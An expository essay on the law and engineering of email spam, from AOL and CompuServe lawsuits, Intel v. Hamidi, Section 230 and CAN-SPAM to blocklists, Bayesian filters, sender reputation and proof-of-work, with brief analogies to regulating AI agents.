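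Cyber sued in March 1996, seeking a declaration that it had a right to reach AOL's members. In September, Judge Charles Weiner (1996) temporarily restrained AOL to preserve the status quo until trial. In November, in *Cyber Promotions, Inc. v. America Online, Inc*, Weiner (1996) ruled for AOL on the constitutional question, because the First Amendment limits what the government may do to speech and AOL was a private company. Cyber compared AOL to a company town whose private owner the Supreme Court had treated as a government because it provided the streets, sewers and policing. Weiner answered that AOL provided no such services, and that Cyber could still reach AOL's members through the web, the post, the telephone or leaflets.

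Many AOL members had written to the judge to complain that they could not get off Cyber's lists, but the ruling did not depend on their letters. As a private company, AOL would have been free to block Cyber even if all six million members had wanted the advertisements.

CompuServe, a rival online service, needed more than permission to block Cyber's mail, because its filters did not work. It had told Cyber's president, Sanford Wallace, to stop in October 1995 and had installed software to screen out his messages. Cyber got past the software by falsifying the information about where its mail came from. CompuServe received almost 10,000 complaints about junk email in November 1996, compared with about 200 the year before.

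CompuServe sued Cyber Promotions for trespass to chattels, an old legal claim for interfering with someone else's movable property, which normally requires the owner to show harm. In *CompuServe Incorporated v. Cyber Promotions, Inc*, decided in February 1997, Graham (1997) found two kinds of harm. Bulk mail used disk space and processing power that CompuServe needed for its subscribers, and the servers used more trying to return undeliverable mail to forged addresses that did not exist. Subscribers, who paid by the minute to sort through the mail, were also cancelling their accounts. Graham ordered Cyber Promotions to stop sending unsolicited advertisements to CompuServe addresses while the case continued.

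Two parts of Graham's reasoning are relevant to later disputes about automated senders. He thought a provider should try reasonable technical defences before going to court. He also doubted that posting a policy against unsolicited email somewhere on the network, as CompuServe had done, was enough to inform strangers. That doubt did not affect this case because Wallace had known of CompuServe's objection.

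Graham also considered whether CompuServe was a public utility, which might have had to carry everyone's mail. He decided it was not, because email was "simply not essential to society", only a minority of people had the equipment for it, and customers could easily change providers. Subscribers who wanted Cyber's advertisements could also switch. The first two reasons are weaker today. The third is the argument that defenders of blocklists made, that unhappy users can leave, and it has the same weakness.

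### The limit set in Intel v. Hamidi

Over 21 months, Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent the company's staff six mass emails criticising its employment practices. Each went to thousands of employees, by one account as many as 35,000. He took people off his list when they asked. Intel demanded that he stop and tried to block him, but he switched to other sending computers, so Intel sued him for trespass to chattels.

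Intel lost *Intel v. Hamidi* in the Supreme Court of California in 2003, by four votes to three according to Samson's *Intel Corp. v. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi*. Hamidi's emails had not damaged or slowed Intel's computers. Intel's real complaint was that the messages' content had distracted employees, and the court's majority answered that an unpleasant letter does not injure the mailbox. The majority did not reject the rulings in bulk-mail cases, because those cases involved far more messages. AOL, for example, had sued one advertiser over more than 92 million messages sent in seven months.

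Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago who supported Intel, argued that a server's owner should be able to exclude anyone, as a landowner can, even without showing harm. He expected most companies to keep accepting mail and links because they benefit from them, and to negotiate over the rest. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that everyone would then need permission from the owner of each server a message passed through. The court thought Epstein's rule might make spammers bear more of the costs they impose but could also make communication much less open, and it left the choice to the legislature.

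The majority also considered whether a "right not to listen" could support Intel's case. It held that only the recipient, or someone acting at the recipient's request, can exercise such a right, and the recipients here were individual employees. Some employees had asked Intel to stop the messages, but nothing showed that Hamidi had written to anyone who had asked him to stop. Justice Janice Rogers Brown, in dissent, thought this treated Intel's system as a public forum. She argued that Intel had spent millions of dollars on the system to make its staff productive and could turn away messages without consulting employees, just as a church can turn away leafleters without polling the congregation.

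Hamidi left companies free to filter whatever they like, but Intel could not get a court order forbidding harmless messages that its filters had missed. The ruling changes little for a receiver whose filters work, but one that can't keep out a persistent sender has to prove damage to get such an order.

The court also discussed programs that collect data from websites. In an earlier case, a federal judge had stopped Bidder's Edge, which compared auction prices, from searching eBay's site about 100,000 times a day. Those searches made up only 1 to 2 percent of eBay's requests, but the judge reasoned that others would copy Bidder's Edge if it won, and that together they could overwhelm the site. In a case about Ticketmaster's site, another judge saw no sign of such imitators and found too little harm. Website owners now bring related cases over AI agents, as Amazon did against Perplexity.

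### Immunity for mistaken blocking

In 1996, Congress largely protected providers from lawsuits by senders whose mail they block. Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act exempts providers and users of online services from liability for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith to restrict access" to material they consider objectionable.

e360 Insight, the marketing firm that had sued Spamhaus, also sued the internet provider Comcast. e360 said that it emailed only people who had agreed to receive its mail, and that it commonly asked them to confirm. Comcast had begun blocking e360's email in 2005. At first Comcast sometimes lifted a block when e360 protested, but by 2007 it refused and showed little interest in discussing the matter.

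In *E360INSIGHT, LLC v. Comcast Corp* (2008), Judge James Zagel dismissed the case without a trial. He presumed that e360 had obeyed the federal spam law but held that obeying it gave e360 no right to have its mail delivered. A provider that blocks mail by mistake is not liable if it acted in good faith. Zagel reasoned that this immunity would be almost useless if Comcast had to prove in court that each blocked message was spam. He also noted that Congress knew filters would stop some wanted mail and that providers could not publish how their filters worked without helping spammers evade them.

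Comcast could discard e360's mail even if, as e360 claimed, Comcast's customers had asked for it and e360 had followed the law. Customers who objected could complain or leave. The provider's judgement was thus nearly as final as the addressee's had been in Rowan 38 years earlier.

Courts applied the same immunity to people who help receivers decide which mail to accept. In California, O'Leary (2007) upheld it in *Pallorium, Inc. v. Jared* for the operator of Osirusoft, the blocklist that listed every address on the internet when it shut down. Zagel cited a case in which the court had protected a company for forwarding spam complaints to internet providers.

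The main way for a sender to overcome the immunity is to show that the provider acted in bad faith. Law professor Eric Goldman's *Internet Access Provider & Blocklist Publishers Denied 230(c)(2) Immunity for Anti-Spam Efforts* describes a suit by a man named Smith, who alleged that Comcast did not object to his emails and blocked them only to get him to buy a more expensive subscription. The court refused to dismiss his claim on immunity grounds at that early stage, because a provider that blocks mail to sell an upgrade does not find the mail objectionable. e360 had made a vaguer allegation that Comcast let other bulk mailers through, and had offered no sworn evidence. Senders rarely know why they were blocked, so few will be able to make an allegation as specific as Smith's.

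### What the CAN-SPAM Act requires

By 2003, providers could refuse mail with little legal risk, but truthful senders could still email anyone in most of the United States. The *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* set national rules for senders and largely let them keep that freedom. The Senate first passed it in October, and President George W. Bush signed it on 16 December.

The Act covers email whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. It sets no minimum number of messages, so it covers even a single sales letter, which Spamhaus would not call spam. It does not cover email from the church that writes to a million people about a prayer meeting. In receipts, product recalls and other messages about an existing purchase or account, it bans only false headers.

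The main duties fall on whoever "initiates" a message, which includes anyone who intentionally pays or induces another person to send it:

- **Truthful headers.** The information about who sent the message and how it travelled must not be materially false or misleading. An accurate address still breaks this rule if the sender obtained it by fraud.
- **Honest subject lines.** The sender must not use a subject line that it knows, or should know, would probably mislead a reasonable recipient about the contents.
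- **A working opt-out.** The message must offer a return address or web link through which the recipient can refuse further advertising, and the link must work for at least 30 days. The sender then has ten business days to stop, and may not sell or pass on the address.
- **Identification.** The message must give a valid postal address and make clear that it is an advertisement. The second part does not apply if the recipient agreed beforehand to receive it.

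The ban on sharing addresses is a sensible response to the 1990s, when asking one spammer to stop could bring mail from many others. But an opt-out binds only the sender who receives it. A person who wants no advertising must opt out with each company separately, and a large company can count each division that mails under its own name as a separate sender.

Collecting addresses from websites by machine, or guessing them by combining names and numbers, increases the penalty for a message that already breaks one of the Act's rules, but does not violate the Act by itself. The Act also made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to send large volumes of commercial mail, such as more than 100 messages in a day, through hijacked computers, with forged headers or from accounts opened under false identities.

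Congress required advance permission only for commercial messages to mobile phones. It told the Federal Communications Commission to write rules that let subscribers avoid these messages unless they had expressly authorised the sender. Opt-in was therefore politically possible in 2003, at least for phones.

Recipients got no right to sue under the Act. It divides enforcement as follows.

| Who can sue | Over what | Damages per message | Cap |
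|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other federal regulators | Any violation of the civil rules | Set by the regulators' general powers | Set by the same powers |
| State attorneys general | False headers, misleading subject lines, unlabelled sexual material, or a pattern of other violations | Up to $250 | $2 million, with no cap for false headers |
| Providers of internet access | False headers, aggravated violations, unlabelled sexual material, or a pattern of other violations | Up to $100 for false headers, up to $25 otherwise | $1 million, with no cap for false headers |
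| Recipients | Nothing | None | None |

States and providers can claim their actual losses instead if these are larger, and a judge can triple the damages for deliberate violations. A provider that proved that a million messages had forged headers could claim up to $100 million before any tripling. If the headers were accurate and the messages only lacked an opt-out link, it could claim no more than $1 million.

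The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, narrowed providers' right to sue in Gordon v. Virtumundo (2009). James Gordon ran a small domain with a few mail accounts, collected the marketing email that arrived there and sued the companies responsible. The court held that Congress had not meant to give providers like him the right to sue. A provider had to have suffered harm typical of email services, such as costs for equipment, bandwidth or staff, and Gordon had made little effort to keep the mail out. The ruling discouraged people from collecting spam in order to sue over it. It also meant that individuals, who had no right to sue, could not gain one by setting up a small mail service.

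Under section 8(c), nothing in the Act affects whether a provider may lawfully adopt "a policy of declining to transmit, route, relay, handle, or store" certain types of email. The clause preserves whatever rights providers already had, including their property rights and the immunity in section 230, without granting a new power to refuse email. This is why Zagel could assume that e360 had complied with CAN-SPAM and still rule against it. Providers can therefore block all of a bulk mailer's advertisements even if the advertisements are legal.

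### The state laws it replaced

Thirty-six states had passed their own spam laws before CAN-SPAM. In *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Coyne (2026) counts 22 that required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line and 26 that let recipients sue. California and Delaware banned unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to it first.

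CAN-SPAM overrode state laws that specifically regulated commercial email, except for rules against falsehood and deception. General state law on trespass, contracts, fraud and computer crime survived, so a suit like CompuServe's remained possible, but a recipient could no longer rely on a state's opt-in rule. The Act did not directly replace state labelling rules. It required the FTC to report on a labelling plan, but the agency's general rule-making power under the Act did not let it demand particular words or marks in ordinary commercial email.

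The strongest argument for one national rule was practical. An email address does not reveal which state its owner lives in, so an honest business could not tell which of 36 state laws applied to a given message. Congress blamed the differences among these laws in part for the states' apparent lack of success against spam. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, one of the bill's main sponsors, said that a "state-by-state patchwork of rules makes no sense" for email. A sender could have solved the problem by following the strictest law, California's, for every message, but California's legislature would then have been setting the rules for the whole country.

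This explains why Congress wanted a single rule, but not why it chose opt-out. A national opt-in law would have been just as uniform, and easier for recipients. Congress had a precedent for opt-in: its 1991 ban on unsolicited fax advertising, which courts upheld partly because fax recipients pay for the paper. The Direct Marketing Association, which represented advertisers, warned that heavy regulation could "strangle electronic commerce at birth".

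Coyne quotes the legal scholar Roger Allan Ford, who wrote in 2005 that CAN-SPAM stopped states from experimenting to find out which rules worked. This was a real loss, though nobody can tell how large. California's opt-in law was due to take effect on 1 January 2004, the same day as CAN-SPAM, so it was never tried in practice.

### Why there is no Do Not Email registry

The Act told the FTC to produce a plan for a national Do Not Email registry, modelled on the popular list for refusing telemarketing calls, and to explain any concerns about it. A registry would have let a person refuse all senders at once, which would have fixed the weakest part of the opt-out system. The FTC asked companies how they would build one for 300 to 450 million addresses. Datamation's *Do Not Spam List Great for Spammers* (2004) reports that 13 replied, and the agency sorted their proposals into three models.

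In June 2004 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2004) told Congress that a do-not-email registry would not reduce spam, might increase it and could not be enforced effectively. Marketers would have to check their mailing lists against the registry, and spammers could use the same check to learn which addresses were real. The FTC said that the registry would become "the National Do Spam List" (quoted in SC Magazine's *FTC forgoes anti spam register*, 2004).

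A telephone registry also reveals working numbers, but telemarketers were easier to trace and each call cost more to make. Email senders could forge a message's origin, so the FTC could not have found out who had misused the list. Holland (2004), in *FTC Says No to DNE Registry (for now)*, quotes the FTC report's conclusion that without authentication, which is technical proof that a message comes from the domain it names, "any registry is doomed to fail". The FTC thought that with authentication, better filtering by providers and better enforcement might make a registry unnecessary.

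The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) therefore called a meeting on authentication for that autumn. In the notice, it said that proof of a message's domain would help providers filter mail and help law enforcement find spammers. A registry had been recipients' one chance to refuse all senders in advance, and it was replaced by a technical project for the companies that ran the servers. Given the evidence in 2004, this was the right decision. But the FTC objected to a registry without authentication, so the case for one might be different where senders can prove who they are.

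### Opt-in in Europe and Canada

The European Union requires senders to get a person's consent before emailing them marketing, a rule that Congress declined to adopt. The requirement is in Article 13 of the EU's 2002 directive on privacy in electronic communications. A company that got a customer's address while selling something may advertise its own similar products without that consent, provided that the customer can easily refuse at the time of the sale and in every later message. The directive protects individuals but lets each member state decide how far to protect companies, so the rules for emailing a business differ from country to country.

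Canada's anti-spam law, most of which took effect in July 2014, also requires consent and applies to text messages as well as email. Consent can be implied, for example by a recent purchase. Regulators can fine a company up to C$10 million for a violation. A provision allowing recipients to sue was due to take effect in July 2017, but the government suspended it shortly beforehand.

| | United States | European Union | Canada |
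|---|---|---|---|
| May a company email a stranger to sell something? | Yes, until told to stop | Not an individual, without prior consent | Generally not without consent |
| Main exception | Prior permission for messages to mobile phones | Existing customers | Implied consent, as from a recent purchase |
| May recipients sue under the spam law? | No | Depends on national law | No, suspended in 2017 |

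Opt-in laws in Europe and Canada require senders to get a recipient's consent before sending mail, while CAN-SPAM lets them send it until the recipient opts out. The difference matters most when there are many senders, because under an opt-out law each new one can send a message before the recipient opts out. Neither kind of law does much to stop a sender that hides its identity or operates from a country that will not cooperate.

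### Whether the laws reduced spam

CAN-SPAM did not visibly reduce spam. In mid-2004 eWeek reported that industry experts widely agreed people were getting more spam than ever. The email security company MX Logic found that 97% of spam in 2004 broke the Act's rules, and AOL saw a 10% increase in spam from overseas. Congress had estimated in 2003 that unsolicited commercial email made up over half of all email, and Coyne puts spam at nearly half of global email today, or about 160 billion messages a day.

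These numbers are weaker evidence against the law than they appear. Coyne gives no method for MX Logic's figure, and the company sold protection against spam. The figure also describes messages rather than senders, so one criminal who sends ten million forged advertisements can affect it more than thousands of shops that obey the rules. Much of the lawful marketing mail that the Act was meant to govern may never have counted as spam. The two estimates of spam's share of email are 23 years apart and use different definitions. Neither measures how much spam people see, because filters stop most of it.

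The CAN-SPAM Act can fairly be judged by whether identifiable companies began to honour opt-outs and whether recipients noticed, and by that standard it probably helped. Unsubscribe links are now standard in commercial email, and the FTC can punish a known company that leaves them out. In 2024 Verkada, a maker of security cameras, agreed to pay $2.95 million over marketing emails that allegedly lacked an opt-out and a postal address. This was the largest penalty the FTC had obtained under the Act, but it took twenty years to reach that sum, which would hardly deter a large company. The FTC also can't collect penalties from forgers it can't find.

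The same division limits what opt-in laws can achieve. Unlike CAN-SPAM, they give law-abiding companies a reason not to write to strangers at all, but they can't do much about the fraudulent mail that made up most of the problem. Congress found that most unsolicited commercial email in 2003 was deceptive in some way, and conceded that legislation would not be enough without better technology and cooperation with other countries.

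### Coyne's case against CAN-SPAM

Coyne thinks the Act did more harm than its poor results suggest. It made unsolicited commercial email legitimate by treating spam as ordinary advertising with an unsubscribe link. It also overrode the states, which stopped them from trying stronger rules, and the movement that had demanded those rules dispersed. The FTC got new duties without new money or staff, and recipients could not make up for the shortfall by suing. Coyne argues that Congress gave up a good opportunity to shift power from advertisers to users, but does not claim that the states would have ended spam.

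The charge that Congress made spam legitimate is partly right. Truthful unsolicited advertisements became lawful nationwide, including in the two states that had voted to ban them. But section 8(c) limited the value of that legal status by leaving providers broad freedom to refuse mail, so their filtering decisions came to matter more than the statute. Coyne's criticism is stronger when it comes to recipients, who lost the right to sue that 26 states had given them and received an unsubscribe link instead.

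Coyne sees the same thing happening with AI. States have passed various AI laws, and industry groups want federal law to override them. Senator Ted Cruz failed to get a ten-year ban on state AI laws through Congress. President Trump then issued an executive order that, in Coyne's account, makes some federal broadband grants depend on states repealing AI laws the administration considers onerous. OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce have both complained of a "patchwork", the word Wyden used in 2003.

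The argument for uniform rules is stronger for email than for some AI laws. A company sending an email often cannot know which state the recipient is in, while an AI company usually knows roughly where its paying customers are and can change some features by state. But it can't easily train a separate model for each state, so a strict state rule about training could bind the whole country, much as California's opt-in law might have. The objection to a patchwork of state laws is therefore more convincing against rules about training than against rules about those features. As with email, the objection supports a national rule but doesn't show that the rule should be weak.

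Coyne's comparison covers what governments may require, not what private parties may refuse. CAN-SPAM reduced the states' power, but section 8(c) expressly left providers free to refuse mail. A federal law that overrides state laws would do far less harm to anyone who wants to keep AI agents out of a mailbox or off a website if it contained a similar clause. To protect recipients as well as providers, the clause would have to cover recipients' own choices, which section 8(c) does not mention.

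## Spam filters, sender reputation and charging for mail, 2002 to 2012

American law left receivers free to refuse almost any mail, so their main problem was deciding which mail to refuse. Between 2002 and 2012 the large receivers came to rely on scores that combine many weak pieces of evidence about a message and its sender, whereas a blocklist gives only a yes or no about a machine. Engineers and economists also tried to reduce bulk mail by making it more expensive to send.

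### What blocklists caught and missed

In *An Empirical Study of Spam Traffic and the Use of DNS Black Lists* (2004), Jaeyeon Jung and Emil Sit compared network traffic at an MIT computer science laboratory in December 2000 and February 2004. Blocklist queries grew from 0.4% to 14% of the laboratory's DNS lookups. Of the spam sources they identified, 80% appeared on at least one of seven popular blocklists. That figure doesn't show how much wanted mail the same lists would have blocked.

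In *Shades of Grey*, Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian (2008) measured how often blocklists flagged wanted mail and how often they missed spam. For about ten days in June 2008, the researchers monitored just over a million messages delivered on a university network of over 7,000 machines and looked up the senders on four blocklists. They used SpamAssassin, a free filter, to decide which messages were spam. In an earlier test on four mailboxes sorted by hand, SpamAssassin had wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the wanted mail and missed about 5% of the spam.

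| Blocklist | Wanted messages it would have stopped | Machines sending wanted mail that it listed | Spam it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 0.2% | 0.5% | 98.4% |
| SORBS | 9.5% | 26.9% | 64.8% |
| SpamCop | 2.3% | 13.6% | 34.9% |
| Spamhaus | 0.6% | 5.2% | 36.3% |

Ten machines sent 80% of the wanted mail. A blocklist that omits those ten will have a low error rate per message, however many small senders it includes. Spamhaus would have stopped about one wanted message in 170, but it listed one in 19 of the machines that sent wanted mail. This supports Jacob's suspicion that blocklists were harder on small networks. SORBS had high error rates both per message and per machine because it also listed large senders, including six of Google's mail servers.

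Even together, SORBS, SpamCop and Spamhaus missed 21% of the spam. Most of the machines they missed sent only a few messages to the university and were active for about a second, which gave list operators very little evidence.

The false positive rates are less reliable than they appear. SpamAssassin can count a blocklist entry as evidence of spam. If it did so here, the study partly compared the lists with themselves and undercounted their mistakes. Raising SpamAssassin's spam threshold from 5 points to 5.5 increased Spamhaus's false positive rate from 0.6% to 4%.

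### Adding up the evidence in a message

SpamAssassin runs many tests on each message, gives points for the ones that suggest spam, and adds them up. A blocklist check is only one of these tests, so a careless listing need not block a sender by itself. In 2003 Taughannock Networks thought a well-tuned mixture of tests was the best filter available, though it put a heavy load on the server and needed new rules whenever spammers changed their mail.

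In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) objected to filters that scored messages in points, because nobody knew what a point meant. He proposed calculating the probability that a message was spam from the words in mail the user had already sorted. A filter that does this is called Bayesian, after Bayes' rule for updating a belief on new evidence.

Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 wanted ones. Suppose a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* wanted ones. The filter gives that word a spam probability of

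p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

If "mortgage" occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the wanted mail, b/B is 0.05 and 2g/G is 0.005, so p is 0.05/0.055, or about 0.91. Graham doubled g to make the filter less likely to stop wanted mail. Without the doubling, p would be about 0.95. He kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and gave words the filter had never seen a probability of 0.4, reasoning that spammers tend to use familiar words.

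When a message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

With only two words, at 0.97 and 0.99, the first product is 0.9603 and the second is 0.03 × 0.01, or 0.0003. The result is 0.9603/0.9606, a 99.97% chance of spam. The formula assumes that each word is independent evidence and that half of all mail is spam. Neither assumption is quite true, but the method tolerates many errors. In one of Graham's examples, eight of the fifteen words, such as "shortest" and "sorry", pointed towards wanted mail. "Madam", "promotion" and "republic", at 0.99 each, still brought the combined probability to 0.9027, just over his threshold of 0.9.

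Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and stopped no wanted mail. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his other mail. He had tested the filter on his own mail, which was easy to filter because he often received messages about the programming language Lisp and no spam mentioned it. The word was therefore strong evidence that a message was wanted.

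He saw this as the point of the design. Every user would have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, and the filter would learn that user's definition of spam. The design would have given recipients more control than blocklists, trespass suits or the CAN-SPAM Act did.

The large providers adopted the spam button but mostly pooled users' reports. A Yahoo presentation on its spam filter placed blocklists, traffic limits, reputation and message inspection before a personal filter and personal safe lists. In that order, a user's preferences affect only mail that the provider's own tests have let through.

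Text-based filters also have a weakness that Graham underestimated. Ramachandran and Feamster pointed out in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* that a spammer can change a message's text very easily, while the people who maintain the filter must keep updating it. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) cites an estimate that there are more than 600 billion billion recognisable ways to misspell "Viagra", and reports from internet providers that spammers adapted to a new filter in as little as two hours.

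### Scoring the sender

Sender reputation is a receiver's estimate of how a sender will behave, computed from the sender's past mail. The sender can't change that history, though it can rewrite the text of its messages in seconds. Most large providers were using sender reputation by the time MAAWG (2009), an industry group for fighting email abuse, published a guide to it.

The most direct evidence is the complaint rate, the share of delivered messages that recipients mark as spam. Mail to spamtraps suggests that the sender collected addresses by machine. Many bounces from addresses that do not exist suggest an old, bought or guessed list. A sudden jump in volume may mean that a spammer has taken over the sending machine.

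All of these signs can mislead. Word to the Wise describes a large provider that deleted a great many abandoned accounts over one weekend. Mail to those accounts began to bounce, and the provider counted bounces against senders, so a newsletter publisher that had changed nothing could suddenly look careless.

Bradley Taylor's *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006) explained how Gmail judged senders by reputation. Anyone can write a false From line, so Gmail first had to establish which domain a message came from. It used SPF, in which a domain publishes the network addresses of the machines that may send its mail, and DomainKeys, in which the domain adds a cryptographic signature to each message. If a domain had not published an SPF record, Gmail guessed which machines belonged to that domain. According to Metro's summary, *Gmail's spam filtering* (2007), these methods could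 authenticate 74% of wanted mail but only about 40% of spam.

Gmail then gave each domain a score from 0 (all spam) to 100 (no spam), based on how its filters had classified the domain's earlier mail and how often users corrected those classifications. Suppose a shop sends 1,000 messages, and Gmail delivers 950 and puts 50 in the spam folder. Users mark 60 of the delivered messages as spam and rescue 10 from the folder. A simplified version of the calculation counts 900 of the 1,000 messages as wanted (950 − 60 + 10), which gives the shop's domain a reputation of 90.

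Most domains scored either below 5 or above 80. Gmail treated mail from the low group as spam and delivered mail from the high group, so only mail from the domains in between needed a closer look at its text. eBay scored 98.2, high enough for Gmail to put it on a list of trusted senders.

Taylor was confident that domains with scores near zero deserved them, because users who disagreed would have rescued the mail from their spam folders. But *The War Against Spam*, a later account of the same system by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, concedes that many users hardly ever looked in those folders, and that people who read their mail through other programs might never use Gmail's spam buttons. A legitimate domain could therefore be stuck with a bad score, because Gmail relied on users to rescue mail that many of them would never see.

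Reputation scoring also moved power towards the largest providers. Anyone, including the owner of an address, can check whether it is on a public blocklist, but Gmail calculated its scores from its own users' clicks and did not share them. A small receiver had too few users to collect enough clicks on its own and still had to rely on blocklists. Taylor would have liked a third party to offer everyone something similar to Gmail's scores. *RepuScore* (Singaraju and Kang, 2007) proposed that organisations pool their judgements of senders for this purpose. Proposals for shared reputation registries for AI agents raise the same question of who holds the records.

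### How a complaint reaches the sender

Large providers set up feedback loops that pass complaints back to the company that sent the mail, because complaints would achieve less if only the receiver knew about them.

1. A recipient clicks the spam button.
2. The receiver adds the complaint to its record of the sender.
3. If the sending platform has registered its network addresses with the receiver, the receiver sends it a copy of the message, often without the recipient's address.
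4. The platform finds a code that it had put in the message, works out which customer and which recipient were involved, and takes the recipient off that customer's list.
5. If one customer attracts many complaints, the platform warns it or closes its account.

Some receivers give senders less detail. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* describes a service that reports the percentage of a sender's mail that recipients marked as spam, and the campaigns involved, but not individual complaints.

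The last step makes complaints effective. One bad customer can get the mail of everyone on a shared address refused, so the platform has a good reason to remove that customer. Unlike the receiver, the platform knows who the customer is and can cut off the account. A "remove" request in the 1990s often brought more spam, but a complaint goes to companies that lose money if they ignore it. Recipients never decide the outcome, but their clicks influence it, whereas they had no influence over blocklists.

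### New senders

A new sender has no record, good or bad. Receivers found ways to let its mail in slowly.

Greylisting, as Taughannock Networks describes it, refuses the first message from any unfamiliar address with a temporary error code. Ordinary mail software tries again in about half an hour, but the programs spammers used in 2003 usually gave up. Greylisting delayed only a few percent of legitimate mail, because most legitimate mail came from familiar addresses. Receivers can also limit how many messages a new sender may deliver. Word to the Wise describes some receivers that put a new sender's mail in the bulk folder to see whether anyone looks for it there and marks it "not spam".

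Spam filters delay mail from an honest new business because it might be a spammer who has just changed address. This is unfair, but economists have shown that some penalty for newcomers is hard to avoid.

### The cost of cheap pseudonyms

A cheap pseudonym is an identity that its owner can easily drop and replace. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens to cooperation when everyone can get one.

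In their model, strangers meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the history attached to a name. If people cannot change their names, full cooperation is stable, because others will punish anyone who has cheated. If new names are free and everyone trusts newcomers, a player can cheat under a new name each round and collect 2 every time.

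Newcomers must therefore do worse than established players by enough to cancel the gain from cheating. Suppose that a tenth of the players leave after each round and newcomers replace them. Cheating once earns 2 instead of 1, and the cheat has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round, under a new name. Suppose also that established players cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings, and that newcomers must accept it.

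- An established player expects 1.06 in the next round, a little more than 1 because of the occasional newcomer to exploit.
- A newcomer expects to lose 0.05.
- Starting again therefore costs 1.11, and 90% of 1.11 is 1.

The gain from cheating exactly equals the loss, so players would benefit from cheating if established players treated newcomers any better. Friedman and Resnick call this arrangement "paying your dues". It reduces the average payoff from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. In this example, the average payoff is about 0.95.

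Friedman and Resnick also considered a rule that was easier on newcomers, under which established players would trust them unless somebody had cheated in the previous round. But in a large population somebody makes a mistake that looks like cheating in almost every round, so newcomers would rarely be trusted. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than "paying dues", in which newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a reputation.

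Unlike in the model, an email receiver that delays a stranger's message gains nothing from the delay itself, and it can read the message before deciding. But the incentive is the same, and limits on new senders work as dues. Spammers also found a way around these limits that the model doesn't include. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen report that spammers opened thousands of accounts at free email services, so their mail arrived with valid authentication and the service's good reputation, and they didn't have to build their own. They had people solve the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups.

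Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to spare honest newcomers. One is an entry fee for each new name, which fails when some players are much richer than others. In one example, a rich player cares a hundredth as much about each dollar as a poor one, and a fee that deters the rich player would be about 111 units. A poor player can expect to gain only about 10 units in total before leaving, so would never join.

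The other is a certificate that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity and signs a pseudonym without seeing it. The cryptographic method works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The applicant stays anonymous but can't start again with a second certificate. This restores full cooperation in the model, as long as somebody can reliably tell one person from another. Email never had such an intermediary, and most of the effort went into fees.

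### Paying with computing time

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested in 1992 that senders could do some computing work for each message instead of paying money. In Hashcash, the best-known version, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, and runs them through a function that outputs a random-looking code. It changes the number until the code begins with enough zeros. This takes many attempts, but the receiver can check the result in one. A few seconds of computing per message would hardly affect an ordinary person but would severely limit someone who sends millions.

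Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how long a computer would have to spend solving a puzzle for each email to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that running a computer cost about $1 a day. Spammers charged around 0.005 cents per message at the time, so they had to send 20,000 a day from each machine to break even. A 4.3-second puzzle would limit each machine to about that number, leaving no profit. But advertisers with high profit margins could afford to pay 0.1 cents per message, as they had before, and a spammer who wanted a modest wage could then live on 2,000 messages a day from each machine. Preventing that would require a 43-second puzzle.

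Spammers could also use hijacked computers. If they controlled a million of them, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate mail would require limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds to solve.

The average computer sent about 60 messages a day, apart from mailing lists, so even this limit would mainly affect people who send more than average. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of a large British internet provider and found that 1.56% of its customers sent more than 250 messages in a day. But spammers' machines run all night, while most people send their mail in a few busy hours, and on an hourly count 13% of customers went over the limit. Mailing lists needed separate treatment because a list could not practically solve a puzzle for every subscriber. Laurie and Clayton assumed that the sender would solve one puzzle to reach the list, and that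 subscribers would accept whatever the list sent them.

Laurie and Clayton accepted that a more complicated scheme might excuse legitimate senders from some of the computational work. But a receiver that already knows which senders to excuse has much less need for puzzles. In *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, a later mailing-list discussion, Clayton recalled how optimistic people had been in 2004, when Bill Gates predicted that such a system would deal with spam within months.

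### Refundable bonds

Loder and colleagues proposed a scheme in which a recipient sets a price for a first message from a stranger, and the stranger deposits that amount in real money. The stranger gets the money back if the recipient is glad to have received the message. Otherwise the recipient can keep it. The scheme relies on senders knowing what is in their messages when recipients do not. A long-lost friend risks almost nothing, while a spammer expects to lose nearly every deposit.

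A bond can do better than even a perfect filter. Suppose an advertisement is worth 20 cents to the sender and wastes 5 cents of the recipient's time. A perfect filter would block it because the recipient doesn't want it. If the sender posts a 10-cent bond and the recipient keeps it, the sender still gains 10 cents and the recipient gains 5. A tax on every message would also discourage such mail, but a central authority would have to set one rate for everybody, and friends would pay it as well as strangers.

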